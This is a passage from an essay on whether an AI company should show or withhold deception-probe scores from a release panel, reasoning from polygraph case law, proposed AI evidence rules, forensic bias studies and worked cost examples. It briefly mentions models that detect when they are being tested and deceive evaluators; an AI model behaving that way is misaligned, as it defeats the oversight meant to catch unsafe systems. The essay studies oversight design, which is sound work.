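| 70% | Studies the critics relied on, cited by Stevens | 2.3 | 37% |
| 87% | Laboratory studies, cited by Thomas | 6.7 | 63% |
| 90% | The top of Stevens's range of 85% to 90% | 9 | 69% |

At the bottom of the range, the test is no better than a coin toss, and at the top it is accurate enough to change the verdict. A gatekeeper can't solve this problem by attaching error rates to the result, because the experts disagree about the error rates. Doubt about a signal's reliability justifies withholding it most strongly in cases like this. Thomas added that even the best examinations leave doubts, so nobody can tell in a particular case whether the examiner is right. People can also learn countermeasures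 that fool the machine. AI developers have a similar worry about models that detect when they are being tested.

Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, thought the polygraph was at least as reliable as much of the evidence courts routinely admit. He described a 1978 experiment in which researchers divided 80 volunteers into 20 groups of four and had one person in each group commit a mock crime. A polygraph examiner, a fingerprint expert, a handwriting expert and an eyewitness each tried to identify the culprit. Counting inconclusive results as failures, the polygraph examiner was right in 90% of cases, the handwriting expert in 85%, the eyewitness in 35% and the fingerprint expert in 20%. Excluding inconclusive results, the fingerprint expert was right every time and the polygraph examiner 95% of the time. These figures probably overstate the polygraph's accuracy, because finding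 one liar among four people is easier than deciding whether one person is lying, and nobody in the experiment faced prison. Stevens's comparison is still a fair challenge to any gatekeeper who holds a new signal to a higher standard than the ones the panel already sees.

Stevens also noted that honest people fail polygraphs more often than liars pass them, which makes a pass more trustworthy than a fail. If 80% of honest people pass and 10% of liars do, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of honesty, while a fail has a ratio of only 4.5 in favour of deception. For the example probe, a flag is stronger evidence than a clear result, with a ratio of 18 compared with about 9.5. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, so a gatekeeper who quotes one may withhold the more useful result.

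### The jury as lie detector

Thomas's argument about the jury started from an old saying that "the jury is the lie detector". An expert on DNA or ballistics tells jurors things they couldn't find out for themselves, but a polygraph examiner only gives them another opinion on whether the witness is truthful, which is their job to decide. Thomas feared that the polygraph's "aura of infallibility" could lead jurors to stop judging truthfulness themselves. He also thought a judge can't tell in advance which examiner will have this effect, so he defended a complete bar over case-by-case rulings.

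Four of the eight justices in the majority refused to join this part. Writing for them, Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with Stevens that the argument "demeans and mistakes the role and competence of jurors". He considered the fear that experts will take over the jury's job by giving opinions on the ultimate issue a "tired argument" that the Federal Rules had mostly abandoned. Stevens expected jurors to follow the judge's instructions about how to treat an expert. He also cited two studies suggesting that jurors weigh polygraph evidence along with everything else, though these could hardly settle how jurors treat forensic evidence in general.

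Even if we accept Thomas's premises, the argument applies poorly to a deception probe. Panel members aren't practised at telling when a language model is lying, and they can't read its activations. The probe would give them information they couldn't get themselves, so it is more like DNA evidence than a polygraph. But they do have to judge whether the model is safe to release, and they could stop doing so if a probe score were presented as the answer to that question.

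The concern about side disputes is easier to apply to a company. The drafters of Military Rule 707 feared a court-martial "degenerating into a trial of the polygraph machine", with long arguments about the questions, the examiner's training and possible countermeasures. A release panel could easily spend its meeting arguing about the probe in the same way. Stevens replied that courts hold such arguments about every expert, and that a rule setting minimum standards would deal with them. In Scheffer's case there would have been little to argue about, since the government had chosen the examiner, the equipment and the questions.

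The government's own use of polygraphs weakened its case for excluding them. The Defense Department ran over 400,000 polygraph examinations between 1981 and 1997, and Kennedy and Stevens both found it odd that the government relied on polygraphs for security decisions but called them too inaccurate for trials. Thomas answered that the government uses them mostly to screen personnel and guide investigations, where a mistake does less harm than a wrong verdict. A company would be making the same distinction if it let its staff use probe flags to choose which transcripts to read but withheld the scores from its release panel. That is consistent, as long as the staff tell the panel what they found in the transcripts.

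The case for withholding also depends on what other evidence the decision maker has. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), the Supreme Court had struck down a complete ban on testimony refreshed by hypnosis because it stopped a defendant from describing a killing to which she was the only eyewitness. Scheffer, by contrast, had told his whole story to the court-martial and lost only an expert's opinion that he was honest. Stevens thought this understated the loss, since few people believe an accused man's unsupported word. Withholding a probe score from a company's panel deprives it of little useful evidence if other evaluations have tested thoroughly for deception, but of a great deal if only the probe has done so.

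*Scheffer* is therefore a weaker precedent for withholding than the vote suggests. The Court decided only that a rule maker may ban a disputed signal. Kennedy, writing for four of the nine justices, doubted that a complete ban was wise, and a fifth, Stevens, thought it was unlawful. Gordon Vaughan, general counsel of the American Polygraph Association, stressed that the ruling left other jurisdictions free to admit polygraphs. At the time, most states had a complete ban, several federal courts left the decision to the trial judge, and New Mexico generally admitted the results.

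### A rule for AI evidence

A federal Rule 707, unrelated to the military one, would cover the output of AI systems. Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on an AI tool, but it may not apply when the witness is a technician who ran the system without knowing how it works. In an abstract posted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the extreme example that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

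The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed to close this gap. If a party offered "machine-generated" evidence without an expert, it would have to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 whenever the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 16, 2026.

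Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, told his colleagues that of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 supported the proposal as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some thought any rule was premature. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) objected that the rule's wording would let in more unreliable testimony. Critics often said that the rule would offer a way to present AI output without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this".

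The committee then rewrote the rule. The new draft, in Furman's (2026) *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general and spells out the four requirements. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies with a low error rate. The other side would also have to get reasonable notice.

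The draft's explanatory note lists what a judge should consider, and most of it would also suit a company deciding whether a probe score is fit for its panel. The judge should ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar enough circumstances, whether its training data represent the population in question, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output. The judge should also ask whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the other side knows enough about how it works to challenge it. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them, though evidence of a low error rate can make up for this.

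Almost all of this concerns reliability. On misuse, the note points out that the other side can cross-examine a human expert but not an AI system, and suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The rule would leave any other risk of misleading jurors to Rule 403. So the draft is a good model for checking a probe's reliability, but it offers little help to a gatekeeper who accepts the probe's figures and doubts that the panel will use them well.

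Courts may never use the new draft. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided against publishing it for comment, and reported this at its parent committee's June meeting. The committee planned to have AI experts and lawyers examine the draft that autumn. Any version was by then more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to AI statements. Judges could then use the rule's existing exceptions to help decide which AI statements to admit.

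### Does any of this apply to experts?

The main objection to borrowing from evidence law is that its exclusion rules were made for untrained jurors. American courts once barred some witnesses under rules like those Bentham attacked in England, and the Supreme Court explained in 1892 that those courts had been "afraid to trust the intelligence of jurors". The rules are much looser when a judge decides alone. A federal appeals court held in 1981 that excluding evidence as unfairly prejudicial makes no sense in a trial without a jury, and another said in 2005 that a judge has less need to screen evidence when screening it only for himself. Under Federal Rule 104(a), a judge deciding whether to admit evidence may consider almost anything, admissible or not. If judges can be trusted this far, perhaps a company should trust a panel of senior technical people too.

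*Scheffer* supports the objection. Kennedy pointed out that the drafters of the military rules had dropped a limit on psychiatric testimony that civilian courts kept. The drafters reasoned that members of a court-martial have to meet legal qualifications and are less likely to let experts sway them. Stevens added that officers who serve on courts-martial typically have a college degree and long experience. The jury argument is therefore even weaker for court-martial members than for civilian jurors.

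But the law may relax its rules for judges out of necessity. A judge has to look at a piece of evidence to decide whether to exclude it, and by then it is too late to keep the judge from seeing it. The relaxed rules therefore don't show that judges can disregard what they have seen. A company can avoid this problem by having one person look at the score and another make the decision.

"Expert" also needs a more precise definition. The officers who tried Scheffer knew about military life, but probably knew no more about polygraphs than a jury would. A release panel might include excellent engineers, lawyers and security specialists who have never converted a hit rate into a probability. The objection is much stronger for members who have worked with probes for years and seen many of them fail. When the evidence committee discussed deepfakes in May 2026, its reporter (the law professor who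 drafts its proposals) argued that judges should decide whether a disputed video is authentic, because they are "repeat players" who will gain experience. A release panel also sees many cases, but it learns from them only if it finds out which flags were right, and it may never find out whether a flag was right about a system it held back.

The objection is much weaker when the reason for withholding is doubtful reliability, the ground on which eight justices agreed. Expertise can help people notice that a stated error rate looks suspicious, but they still can't know the correct rate if nobody has measured it.

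Withholding a score because of expected misuse is harder to justify for an expert panel than for a jury. Ahlstrom-Vij puts the burden of proof on the gatekeeper, who would need evidence that people like the panel's members misread this kind of score, even after an explanation, and that they make worse decisions with it. A company could collect some of that evidence by giving the panel old cases with known outcomes, showing the score in half of them and comparing the decisions. The gatekeeper has no case for hiding the score if the members decide at least as well with it, but if they decide worse, their seniority is not a reason to show it to them.

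## The case for controlling when and how a signal is shown

People who hold the middle position think a company can usually keep a panel from misreading a signal without withholding the information it provides. They would show members the signal, but control when they see it, what form it takes and how far they are free to react to it. Most of the methods for doing this come from crime laboratories, courts and hospitals. Researchers have tested some of them on professionals and others only on members of the public.

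### Judgment before score

The best-known method is to have people commit to a judgment before they see the signal. Each panel member would read everything except the probe score, write down a probability of danger, and only then see the score. Forensic scientists call their version sequential unmasking, which Krane, Ford and colleagues proposed in *Sequential Unmasking* (2008). They were worried about DNA analysts who already know a suspect's profile when they interpret a sample from a crime scene. Such samples are often ambiguous, for example because they mix DNA from several people or contain too little for the test to detect all the alleles (the genetic variants that make up a profile). An analyst who knows the suspect's alleles may unintentionally interpret the unclear parts to match them.

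Their procedure has five steps:

1. A case manager, who knows the whole case, decides what to test and keeps information about suspects away from the analyst.
2. The analyst interprets the crime-scene sample alone, recording its alleles, the number of people who contributed to it and the chance that the test missed something. The analyst also writes down which alleles would include or exclude a person.
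3. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA ought to be there, such as the victim, and updates the record.
4. The laboratory calculates how common it is for someone to fit the remaining profile.
5. The analyst sees the suspects' profiles and compares them with the record.

Analysts could still revise their first reading after the last step if they documented the change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too lenient because a documented change can still be biased. Their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, also has examiners record their confidence in the first reading. Examiners could revise a tentative reading fairly easily, but the laboratory could forbid changes to a confident one or require a blind review by a colleague. Alternatively, a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis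 but not delete from it.

The written estimate also helps the chair of a release panel notice when a member overweights a flag. A member who wrote down 10% and then saw a flag from the 90%/5% probe should end up at about 67%, provided the probe adds information that the other evidence didn't already include. If the member ends up at 90% instead, the chair can see the jump and ask about it. After a few dozen decisions, the company would also know whether its panel tends to overweight flags, which a gatekeeper needs to know before withholding anything.

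A panel, though, has to put all the evidence together, whereas a DNA analyst answers one narrow question and can do without most of the case file. In an AI company, the people most like the analyst are the testers who write reports for the panel. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes a DNA examiner who knows that an eyewitness has picked out the suspect, and whose conclusion leans that way. The court then counts the eyewitness twice, once directly and once through the DNA. If testers know about a flag and their report merely echoes it, the panel may likewise multiply the odds of danger by 18 twice. At a base rate of 1%, that would raise the probability of danger to 77% instead of 15%. Withholding the flag from the testers until they have finished would prevent this while still giving the panel all the evidence.

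Supporters of unmasking are more confident that it improves forensic decisions than the evidence warrants. In reply to the 2008 proposal, the biologist Jeffrey Wells argued that nobody knew how common the bias was in DNA work, so nobody would know whether the procedure had helped. Krane's group answered with a list of studies from other forensic fields. Brent Ostrum then read eight of them and found that four had tested only students. Two had tested qualified fingerprint experts, but one had only five and the other only six, and the bias mostly pushed those experts away from declaring a match. A study of 180 mental health experts had found no significant bias. A later review, *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, concludes that flaws in the studies limit what we can learn from them about real casework.

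The evidence on second opinions is somewhat better. Firearms examiners often have a colleague verify their conclusion. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) report finding only one study of this practice. The odds that the second examiner disagreed were five times higher when they didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. The study used real cases in which the correct answers were unknown, so it shows that knowing a colleague's conclusion changes professionals' judgments, but not that hiding it makes them more accurate.

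Radiologists using AI scores are the closest comparison to decision makers using a probe score, and one study of them is evidence against the method. In *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance Utilizing Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Barinov, Jairaj and colleagues, 2018), three radiologists judged each of 500 breast ultrasound cases unaided, then judged it again after seeing an AI system's score. At least four weeks later, they judged 450 of the cases with the score visible from the start. The table shows the AUROC for each radiologist.

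| Radiologist | Without the score | Own judgment first, then the score | Score from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| 2 | 0.754 | 0.767 | 0.831 |
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.799 |

All three improved significantly when they had the score from the start, but none did when they judged before seeing it. Barinov and colleagues suspect that a radiologist who has already formed an opinion sticks to it when the score contradicts it. The study was small, some of the researchers worked for the vendor, and everyone completed the judgment-first round before the other, so practice may explain part of the difference.

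The result makes sense because the AI system scored 0.865 by itself, better than any of the radiologists, so anything that made them rely on it less was likely to reduce their accuracy. Judging first helps people who would otherwise give a signal too much weight but harms those who already give it too little, so the gatekeeper needs to know which of these its panel tends to do.

The type of task may matter too. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a review of how radiologists find lung nodules, sensitivity (the share of nodules found) was about two percentage points higher when radiologists saw the AI's results after their own reading than when they saw them during it, although reading first took longer. Someone searching for nodules benefits from looking everywhere before the software points somewhere. Testers looking for bad behaviour in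 transcripts do similar work, while the panel's verdict is more like a diagnosis. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, describes the data on this comparison as limited and the results as varied, so a company shouldn't put much weight on a two-point difference.

Writing down a judgment first doesn't stop people from changing it when they see advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already given their own assessment moved on average about halfway to the AI's, and they moved further under time pressure. Moving halfway may be about right if the AI is as good as the expert. The literature review in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that people often discount advice that is far from their first judgment, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's judgment even when they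 strongly disagreed with it.

### Choosing the format

The staff also have to decide how to describe the score. When the example probe flags a system, they could say that it flags only 5% of safe systems, or that it is 18 times as likely to flag a dangerous system as a safe one. Or they could say that the flag gives "moderate support" to the view that the system is dangerous, the label a British forensic association recommends for likelihood ratios between 10 and 100. Forensic experts can report a match in the same three ways, as a random match probability, a likelihood ratio or a verbal equivalent.

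*Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) compared the three formats in an online experiment with 541 American adults. Participants read about a man accused of a sexual assault. He had been near the scene, but he didn't fit the victim's first description and had a plausible alibi. When told that a DNA or shoeprint test was inconclusive, 3.6% voted to convict. They were then asked to suppose that the test had found a match, which an expert described as either moderate evidence (1 in 100, or its equivalent) or very strong evidence (1 in a million). This time, 24.1% voted to convict on the DNA evidence and 9.9% on the shoeprint evidence, even though the expert gave the same figures for both.

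Stronger evidence led to significantly more convictions only when the expert gave a match probability. When participants estimated the odds of guilt, they responded to the strength of DNA evidence whichever format the expert used, but to the strength of shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave a match probability. When they instead ticked one of 17 options from "impossible" to "certain", the format made no significant difference. So match probabilities may have an advantage, but it depends on how participants are asked to judge guilt.

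Thompson and Newman also checked whether people gave the match the weight their own beliefs implied. They asked each participant how likely an innocent man was to be incriminated by coincidence, a laboratory error or planted evidence, and calculated how much that participant's estimate of guilt should have changed. On the 17-option scale, people changed their estimates by about the right amount for DNA, but by too little for shoeprints, by a factor of about 30. People who wrote the odds in a blank space changed their estimates much less. The median participant treated the match as if its likelihood ratio were 1.5, when the median ratio implied by their own beliefs was about 98. A company that asks panel members to record estimates should therefore consider the answer form as well as how it presents the score.

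Many participants also misread what the expert had said. A common mistake would be to hear that 5% of safe systems get a flag and conclude that a flagged system has a 5% chance of being safe. If the base rate of dangerous systems is 1%, that chance is 85%. In the experiment, 86% of those who heard a likelihood ratio accepted at least one statement containing this kind of mistake, compared with 78% for match probabilities and 26% for verbal equivalents. Participants nevertheless rated their understanding at 6 out of 7 on average. The verbal format did well partly because it contained no number to misread, but the verdicts of those who heard it didn't respond to the strength of the evidence. None of the three formats includes the base rate, so a panel may do better with a statement such as "of every 135 systems flagged, 90 are dangerous", which Thompson and Newman did not test.

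Adding error rates sometimes changes the weight people give to evidence. Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, found that laypeople gave a match about the same weight whether the examiner simply reported it or called an error a practical impossibility. They gave it less weight when the examiner admitted that it could be wrong, but this effect shrank if the examiner also explained the method. A slide on how the probe works might therefore reduce the benefit of the slide on how often it fails.

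Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, had 900 people read about a robbery in which only one piece of evidence linked the defendant to the crime. Instructions about error rates reduced guilty votes when that evidence was a fingerprint match, unless the expert had already expressed the match as a likelihood ratio. The instructions did not reduce guilty votes when the evidence was voice comparison, a newer technique that participants trusted less to begin with. Error rates seem to help mainly when people initially believe a method is nearly infallible. Members of a release panel probably differ in whether they trust deception probes as much as fingerprints or only as much as voice comparison.

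All of these format experiments, and those that tested a warning about polygraph results, used laypeople. They mostly measured how much weight people gave the evidence, and a drop in convictions doesn't show that the verdicts got better.

A more radical format leaves the number out. Fingerprint databases return a list of candidates with a similarity score for each. According to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, one police service is considering removing the scores and shuffling the list, though this needs more research. A company could similarly mix transcripts the probe flagged with others it didn't, and ask panel members which look deceptive.

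### Fixing the response in advance

Under the third method, the company decides before running the probe how it will respond to each result. For example, a flag might delay the release until staff have read the flagged transcripts and run a second kind of test. Because the response is already set, panel members aren't asked to weigh the flag and so can't give it too much weight.

The ultrasound software comes close to using binding triggers. It divides its score, which runs from 0 to 1, into four equal bands from "benign" to "malignant", each tied to a clinical course of action. The radiologists could still overrule it, so Barinov and colleagues did not test binding triggers. But they found a weakness that binding triggers would share. When they randomly shifted the edges of the area the software examined, about 3% of cases crossed the line between "probably benign" and "suspicious", where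 a change matters most for treatment. A binding trigger would lead to different actions for scores of 0.49 and 0.51, which a person would treat as nearly the same.

The larger difficulty is that someone has to choose the trigger. Suppose a company wants to hold any system with more than a 20% chance of being dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4, and its rule is to hold a system after a flag and release it after a clear result. A flag multiplies the odds by 18, so it puts them above 1 to 4 only if the base rate is above about 1.4% (odds of 1 to 72). A clear result divides the odds by 9.5, so it puts them below 1 to 4 only if the base rate is below about 70%. Outside that range, the rule is wrong for one of the two results. Whoever writes the rule is therefore guessing a base rate and deciding how bad a wrong release is compared with a needless delay, which are judgments the panel would otherwise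 have made.

Better measurement doesn't settle when an examiner should be allowed to answer "inconclusive". Scurich and Albright hope that automated scores for the similarity of bullets could help set thresholds for that answer. In a 2023 proficiency test with bullets from different guns, most of the similarity scores were very low, but the examiners' most common answer was still "inconclusive", and the testing company accepted it as correct.

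Supporters can reply that it is better to make these judgments early, when nobody knows which model will get a flag or whose launch it will delay. The company can also test the rule on past cases. The rule doesn't need a single base rate either. If panel members have already written down their estimates, a flag can stop the release whenever the panel's estimate was above 1.4%. The panel would then judge the risk, with arithmetic determining how much weight the flag gets. This combination is attractive, but triggers have the least direct evidence of the four methods, from professionals or anyone else. OpenAI compares results with preset levels and then makes a "holistic judgment", which leaves the weighing to people.

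### Letting a reviewer interpret the score

The last method gives the score to a technical reviewer, who tells the panel what to make of it. This technically withholds the score from the panel, but the reviewer still conveys its content. The reviewer's role resembles that of the case manager in a DNA laboratory. Dror recommends a similar division of roles in court, where one judge would decide whether evidence is admissible and another would hear the case.

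The effect of a review depends heavily on what the reviewer tells the panel. If the reviewer says "I would treat this flag as having a likelihood ratio of 3, not 18", members can combine that assessment of the probe with their own estimates. "I'm not worried about this model" already includes the reviewer's opinion of all the other evidence, which the panel will then count again. A reviewer who reports only the results that seem worrying goes further and decides what the panel sees, without the fixed rule that selective disclosure requires.

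Members may also defer to the reviewer instead of the score. In the firearms study, the first examiner's conclusion had a stronger effect on those who knew it when that examiner had the higher professional status. A second reviewer can protect against this only if they don't know what the first one thought. In April 2024 an Oregon court barred prosecutors from telling jurors that another examiner had verified a firearms match, because the verifier had known the first result.

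Extra opinions can also make people rely too little on good advice. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three randomized experiments in which people who always saw a second opinion next to an AI's recommendation relied on the AI less when it was wrong, but also less when it was right. When people could choose whether to ask a peer for a second opinion, they sometimes relied less on the AI's wrong recommendations without relying less on its right ones. So it may be better to have a reviewer available for questions than to open every meeting with the reviewer's verdict.

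### Leaks and guesses

Every method that delays or hides a score can fail if someone mentions the score informally. The chair might then ask members to ignore what they heard. Judges often give jurors similar instructions, but few lawyers expect them to work. Justice Robert Jackson called the idea that they cure prejudice an "unmitigated fiction". Dror warns that trying to suppress a bias can even strengthen it.

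Sklansky, in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), argues that this pessimism has gone too far. He thinks the instructions probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others, and that calling them a useful fiction has let courts avoid finding out when they work best. Courts also use limiting instructions, which let jurors use evidence for one purpose but not another. A chair could similarly tell members to use a leaked score to decide whether to order more tests, but not to decide whether the model is safe. Following that instruction is less demanding than forgetting the score. Estimates that members sealed before the leak are a better safeguard, because the chair can go back to them regardless of what members remember.

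Saying nothing about a signal also causes a problem, because people speculate about what they aren't told. *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001), which draws on videotaped deliberations of 40 civil juries in Arizona, disputes the assumption behind rules that keep topics from jurors, which is that jurors won't consider a topic unless someone raises it. It argues that such rules work only for some topics. American civil juries usually don't hear whether a defendant has insurance, for example, but any juror who drives can wonder about it. Thompson and Newman likewise expected people to hold a missing forensic test against the prosecution, so they told participants at first that the test was inconclusive instead of not mentioning one.

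Panel members know more about probes than jurors know about a defendant's insurance, so they will probably wonder about a missing score. If the company only delays the score, the chair can tell them that it exists and when they will see it, which leaves them little to guess. If a reviewer knows the score but never shares it, members may try to infer it from the reviewer's tone. The company would also have to follow the same steps on the same schedule for every model. If the reviewer asks for an extra week only after a flag, the panel will soon learn that an extra week means a flag.

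## When withholding beats showing: models and worked numbers

A signal can only help or harm a decision by changing it. Seeing the signal turns some wrong decisions into right ones and some right ones into wrong ones. Withholding it is better when the harm from the new errors outweighs the benefit from the corrections. Good's theorem rules this out for a panel that reasons correctly and wants what the company wants, so the case for withholding has to start from a specific way in which a real panel reasons incorrectly or wants something different.

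### Too much trust in a clear result

Take the 90%/5% probe again, at a base rate of 10% and with a cost of 5 for holding back a safe system. When releasing a dangerous system cost 100, the probe cut the expected cost from 4.5 per system to 1.225. Now raise that cost to 1,000, as a company might if it were about to publish weights that it could never recall. Over 1,000 systems, the costs would on average be:

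| | Flag | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 45 × 5 = 225 | 855 × 5 = 4,275 | 4,500 |
| Release | 90 × 1,000 = 90,000 | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | 100,000 |

At this cost, a correct user ignores the clear results and holds every system. This costs 4.5 per system, the same as without the probe.

A panel that treats a clear result as proof of safety does much worse. It holds the flagged systems at a cost of 225 and releases all 865 clear ones. Ten of those are dangerous and cost 10,000 in total, so the average cost is 10.225 per system, more than twice what it would be without the probe.

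L is the loss from releasing a dangerous system. With the probe, the trusting panel's average loss is 0.225 + 0.01L per system. Without it, if L is above 45, the panel would hold every system and its average loss would be 4.5. The two losses are equal when L is 427.5, so showing the probe does harm above that value.

| Cost of releasing a dangerous system | No probe | Correct user | Panel that trusts every clear result |
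|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 1.225 | 1.225 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 3.225 | 3.225 |
| 427.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10.225 |

A correct user stops releasing systems after a clear result at the same point, when 10L exceeds 4,275. The two crossovers coincide because the trusting panel holds flagged systems, as it would without the probe, so the probe only changes what the panel does with clear ones. If the panel has no other evidence about individual systems, showing the probe does harm exactly when a correct user would not act on a clear result. Withholding the probe in those cases loses nothing, because even a perfect reasoner would have no use for it.

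A less naive panel can make the same mistake. At a cost of 1,000, the panel should release the system only if the chance of danger is below about 0.5%, and the actual chance after a clear result is 1.2%. A panel that reasoned perfectly but thought the hit rate was 96% instead of 90% would put the chance just below the threshold and release the system.

When the panel has other evidence about a system, withholding the probe's result for only some systems can work better than always showing or always withholding it. Suppose the cost of a dangerous release is 100 again, and expert reports divide the 1,000 systems into 100 worrying ones, of which 50 are dangerous, and 900 others, of which 50 are also dangerous. The probe's error rates are the same in both groups. A panel that trusts the probe has an average cost of 1.225 per system, far below the 4.5 without the probe, so the company shouldn't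 withhold it altogether. But a worrying system with a clear result still has a 9.5% chance of being dangerous, well above the 4.8% threshold, and the panel releases it anyway. If the gatekeeper withheld the probe for the worrying group only, the panel would hold all of those systems, and the average cost would fall to about 0.96.

### Too little trust

A panel that underweights a signal can waste it, but underweighting alone can't make showing the signal worse than withholding it. If a dangerous release carries a loss of 100, a clear result should lower the panel's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 1.2%. A sceptical panel that lowers its estimate only to 3% is still below the 4.8% threshold, so it correctly releases the system. A panel that lowers its estimate only to 6% holds the system, as it would have done without the probe, so it misses the benefit of releasing it but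 is no worse off.

This holds for any threshold. The sceptical panel's estimate always lies between its starting estimate and the correct one, so if it has crossed the threshold, the correct estimate has too, and someone using the signal correctly would have made the same change. The result also holds with more options, such as a restricted release, because the gap in expected loss between any two options changes linearly with the probability of danger. If the panel's new option looked worse than the old one at the starting estimate and looks better at the panel's current estimate, its advantage is at least as large at the correct estimate.

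Evidence that a panel ignores probe scores is therefore no reason to hide them, except perhaps to save time. A gatekeeper needs evidence of a different failing, and it must be more specific than "the panel uses the probe badly." A panel that dismisses flags but believes every clear result underweights the flags and overweights the clear results, and only the overweighting can justify withholding.

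### When a signal crowds out better judgement

Displacement can do harm even when the signal is more accurate than the people who see it. Suppose reviewers working alone judge 85% of cases correctly. A signal is right on 97.5% of familiar cases, which make up 80% of the total, and on 60% of unfamiliar ones. Reviewers who see the signal stop doing their own work and follow it.

| Policy | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | All cases |
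|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the signal | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Always show it | 97.5% | 60% | 90% |
| Show it only on familiar cases | 97.5% | 85% | 95% |

Selective disclosure halves the errors that remain when the signal is shown everywhere, from 10% of cases to 5%. A company that compared only the first two policies would miss this improvement and show the signal everywhere.

The gain depends on how well the gatekeeper can tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. If the gatekeeper misclassifies a fraction e of familiar cases and the same fraction of unfamiliar cases, accuracy is 95% minus 15e percentage points. At e = 1/3, accuracy falls to 90%, the same as when the gatekeeper shows the signal in every case. A gatekeeper who sorts well could instead show the signal and warn reviewers when a case is unfamiliar, telling them that the signal is right only 60% of the time on such cases.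 Withholding is better than this warning only if reviewers would follow the signal despite it.

Showing the signal in every case stops being better than never showing it if familiar cases fall below two-thirds of the total, or if errors on unfamiliar cases do enough harm. Over 1,000 cases, always showing the signal removes 100 errors on familiar cases and adds 50 on unfamiliar ones, so never showing it is better if an error on an unfamiliar case does more than twice as much harm as one on a familiar case. A new AI system with new abilities might well make unfamiliar cases more common and errors on them more harmful.

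### Costly attention

The reviewers in the displacement example are simply lazy. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) shows that the same displacement can happen with fully rational jurors if understanding evidence takes effort. The juror in the model weighs that effort against the benefit of a correct verdict, while society cares only about whether the verdict is correct.

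In one example, a juror must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. Any speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and a wrong verdict costs 100. One piece of evidence is easy to process, at a cost of 5, and shows whether the speed was between 0 and 20. The other is hard, at a cost of 35, and shows whether it was between 10 and 50. Together they show whether the car was going faster than 50.

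| Evidence the juror processes | Payoff to the juror | Payoff to society |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −50 | −50 |
| Easy only | −35 | −30 |
| Hard only | −45 | −10 |
| Both | −40 | 0 |

If the judge admits the easy evidence, the juror processes only that, and society's payoff is −30. If the judge excludes it, the juror processes the hard evidence rather than none, and society's payoff is −10. In a release decision, the easy evidence could be a probe score, and the hard evidence could be a long report from expert testers.

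Improving the easy evidence can make verdicts less accurate. If it showed only whether the speed was between 0 and 10, it would be so weak that the juror would process both pieces and always reach the right verdict. If it is refined to cover 0 to 20, the juror processes only the easy piece. So a judge might admit a weak version of some evidence and exclude a better one. Similarly, a company's panel might read the testers' report while the probe is weak but stop reading it once the probe improves.

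Excluding evidence doesn't help when the pieces are complementary, meaning that each is more useful alongside the others, as long as processing one piece doesn't make the next harder to process. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report how often a model refuses dangerous requests together with how much harm it could do, and these two results are probably complementary. A probe score and a testers' report on the same kind of deception are more likely to be substitutes, in which case hiding the one that is easier to process may help.

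Because whether to exclude a piece of evidence depends heavily on what else is in the file, Lester and colleagues conclude that judges should have wide discretion instead of fixed rules of exclusion. This is a problem for selective disclosure, which needs a rule fixed beforehand. A gatekeeper with wide discretion can also abuse it. Their model leaves out this risk because it assumes a judge who wants only the best verdict.

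The judge in the model can only exclude evidence, but a company has other options. In the speed example, reducing the effort of processing the hard evidence from 35 to anything below 30 would lead the juror to process both pieces, which is better for society than excluding the easy one. A company could get a similar effect by making the testers' report clearer, or by requiring panel members to answer questions about it before the meeting. It should try these before withholding the signal.

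### Blame

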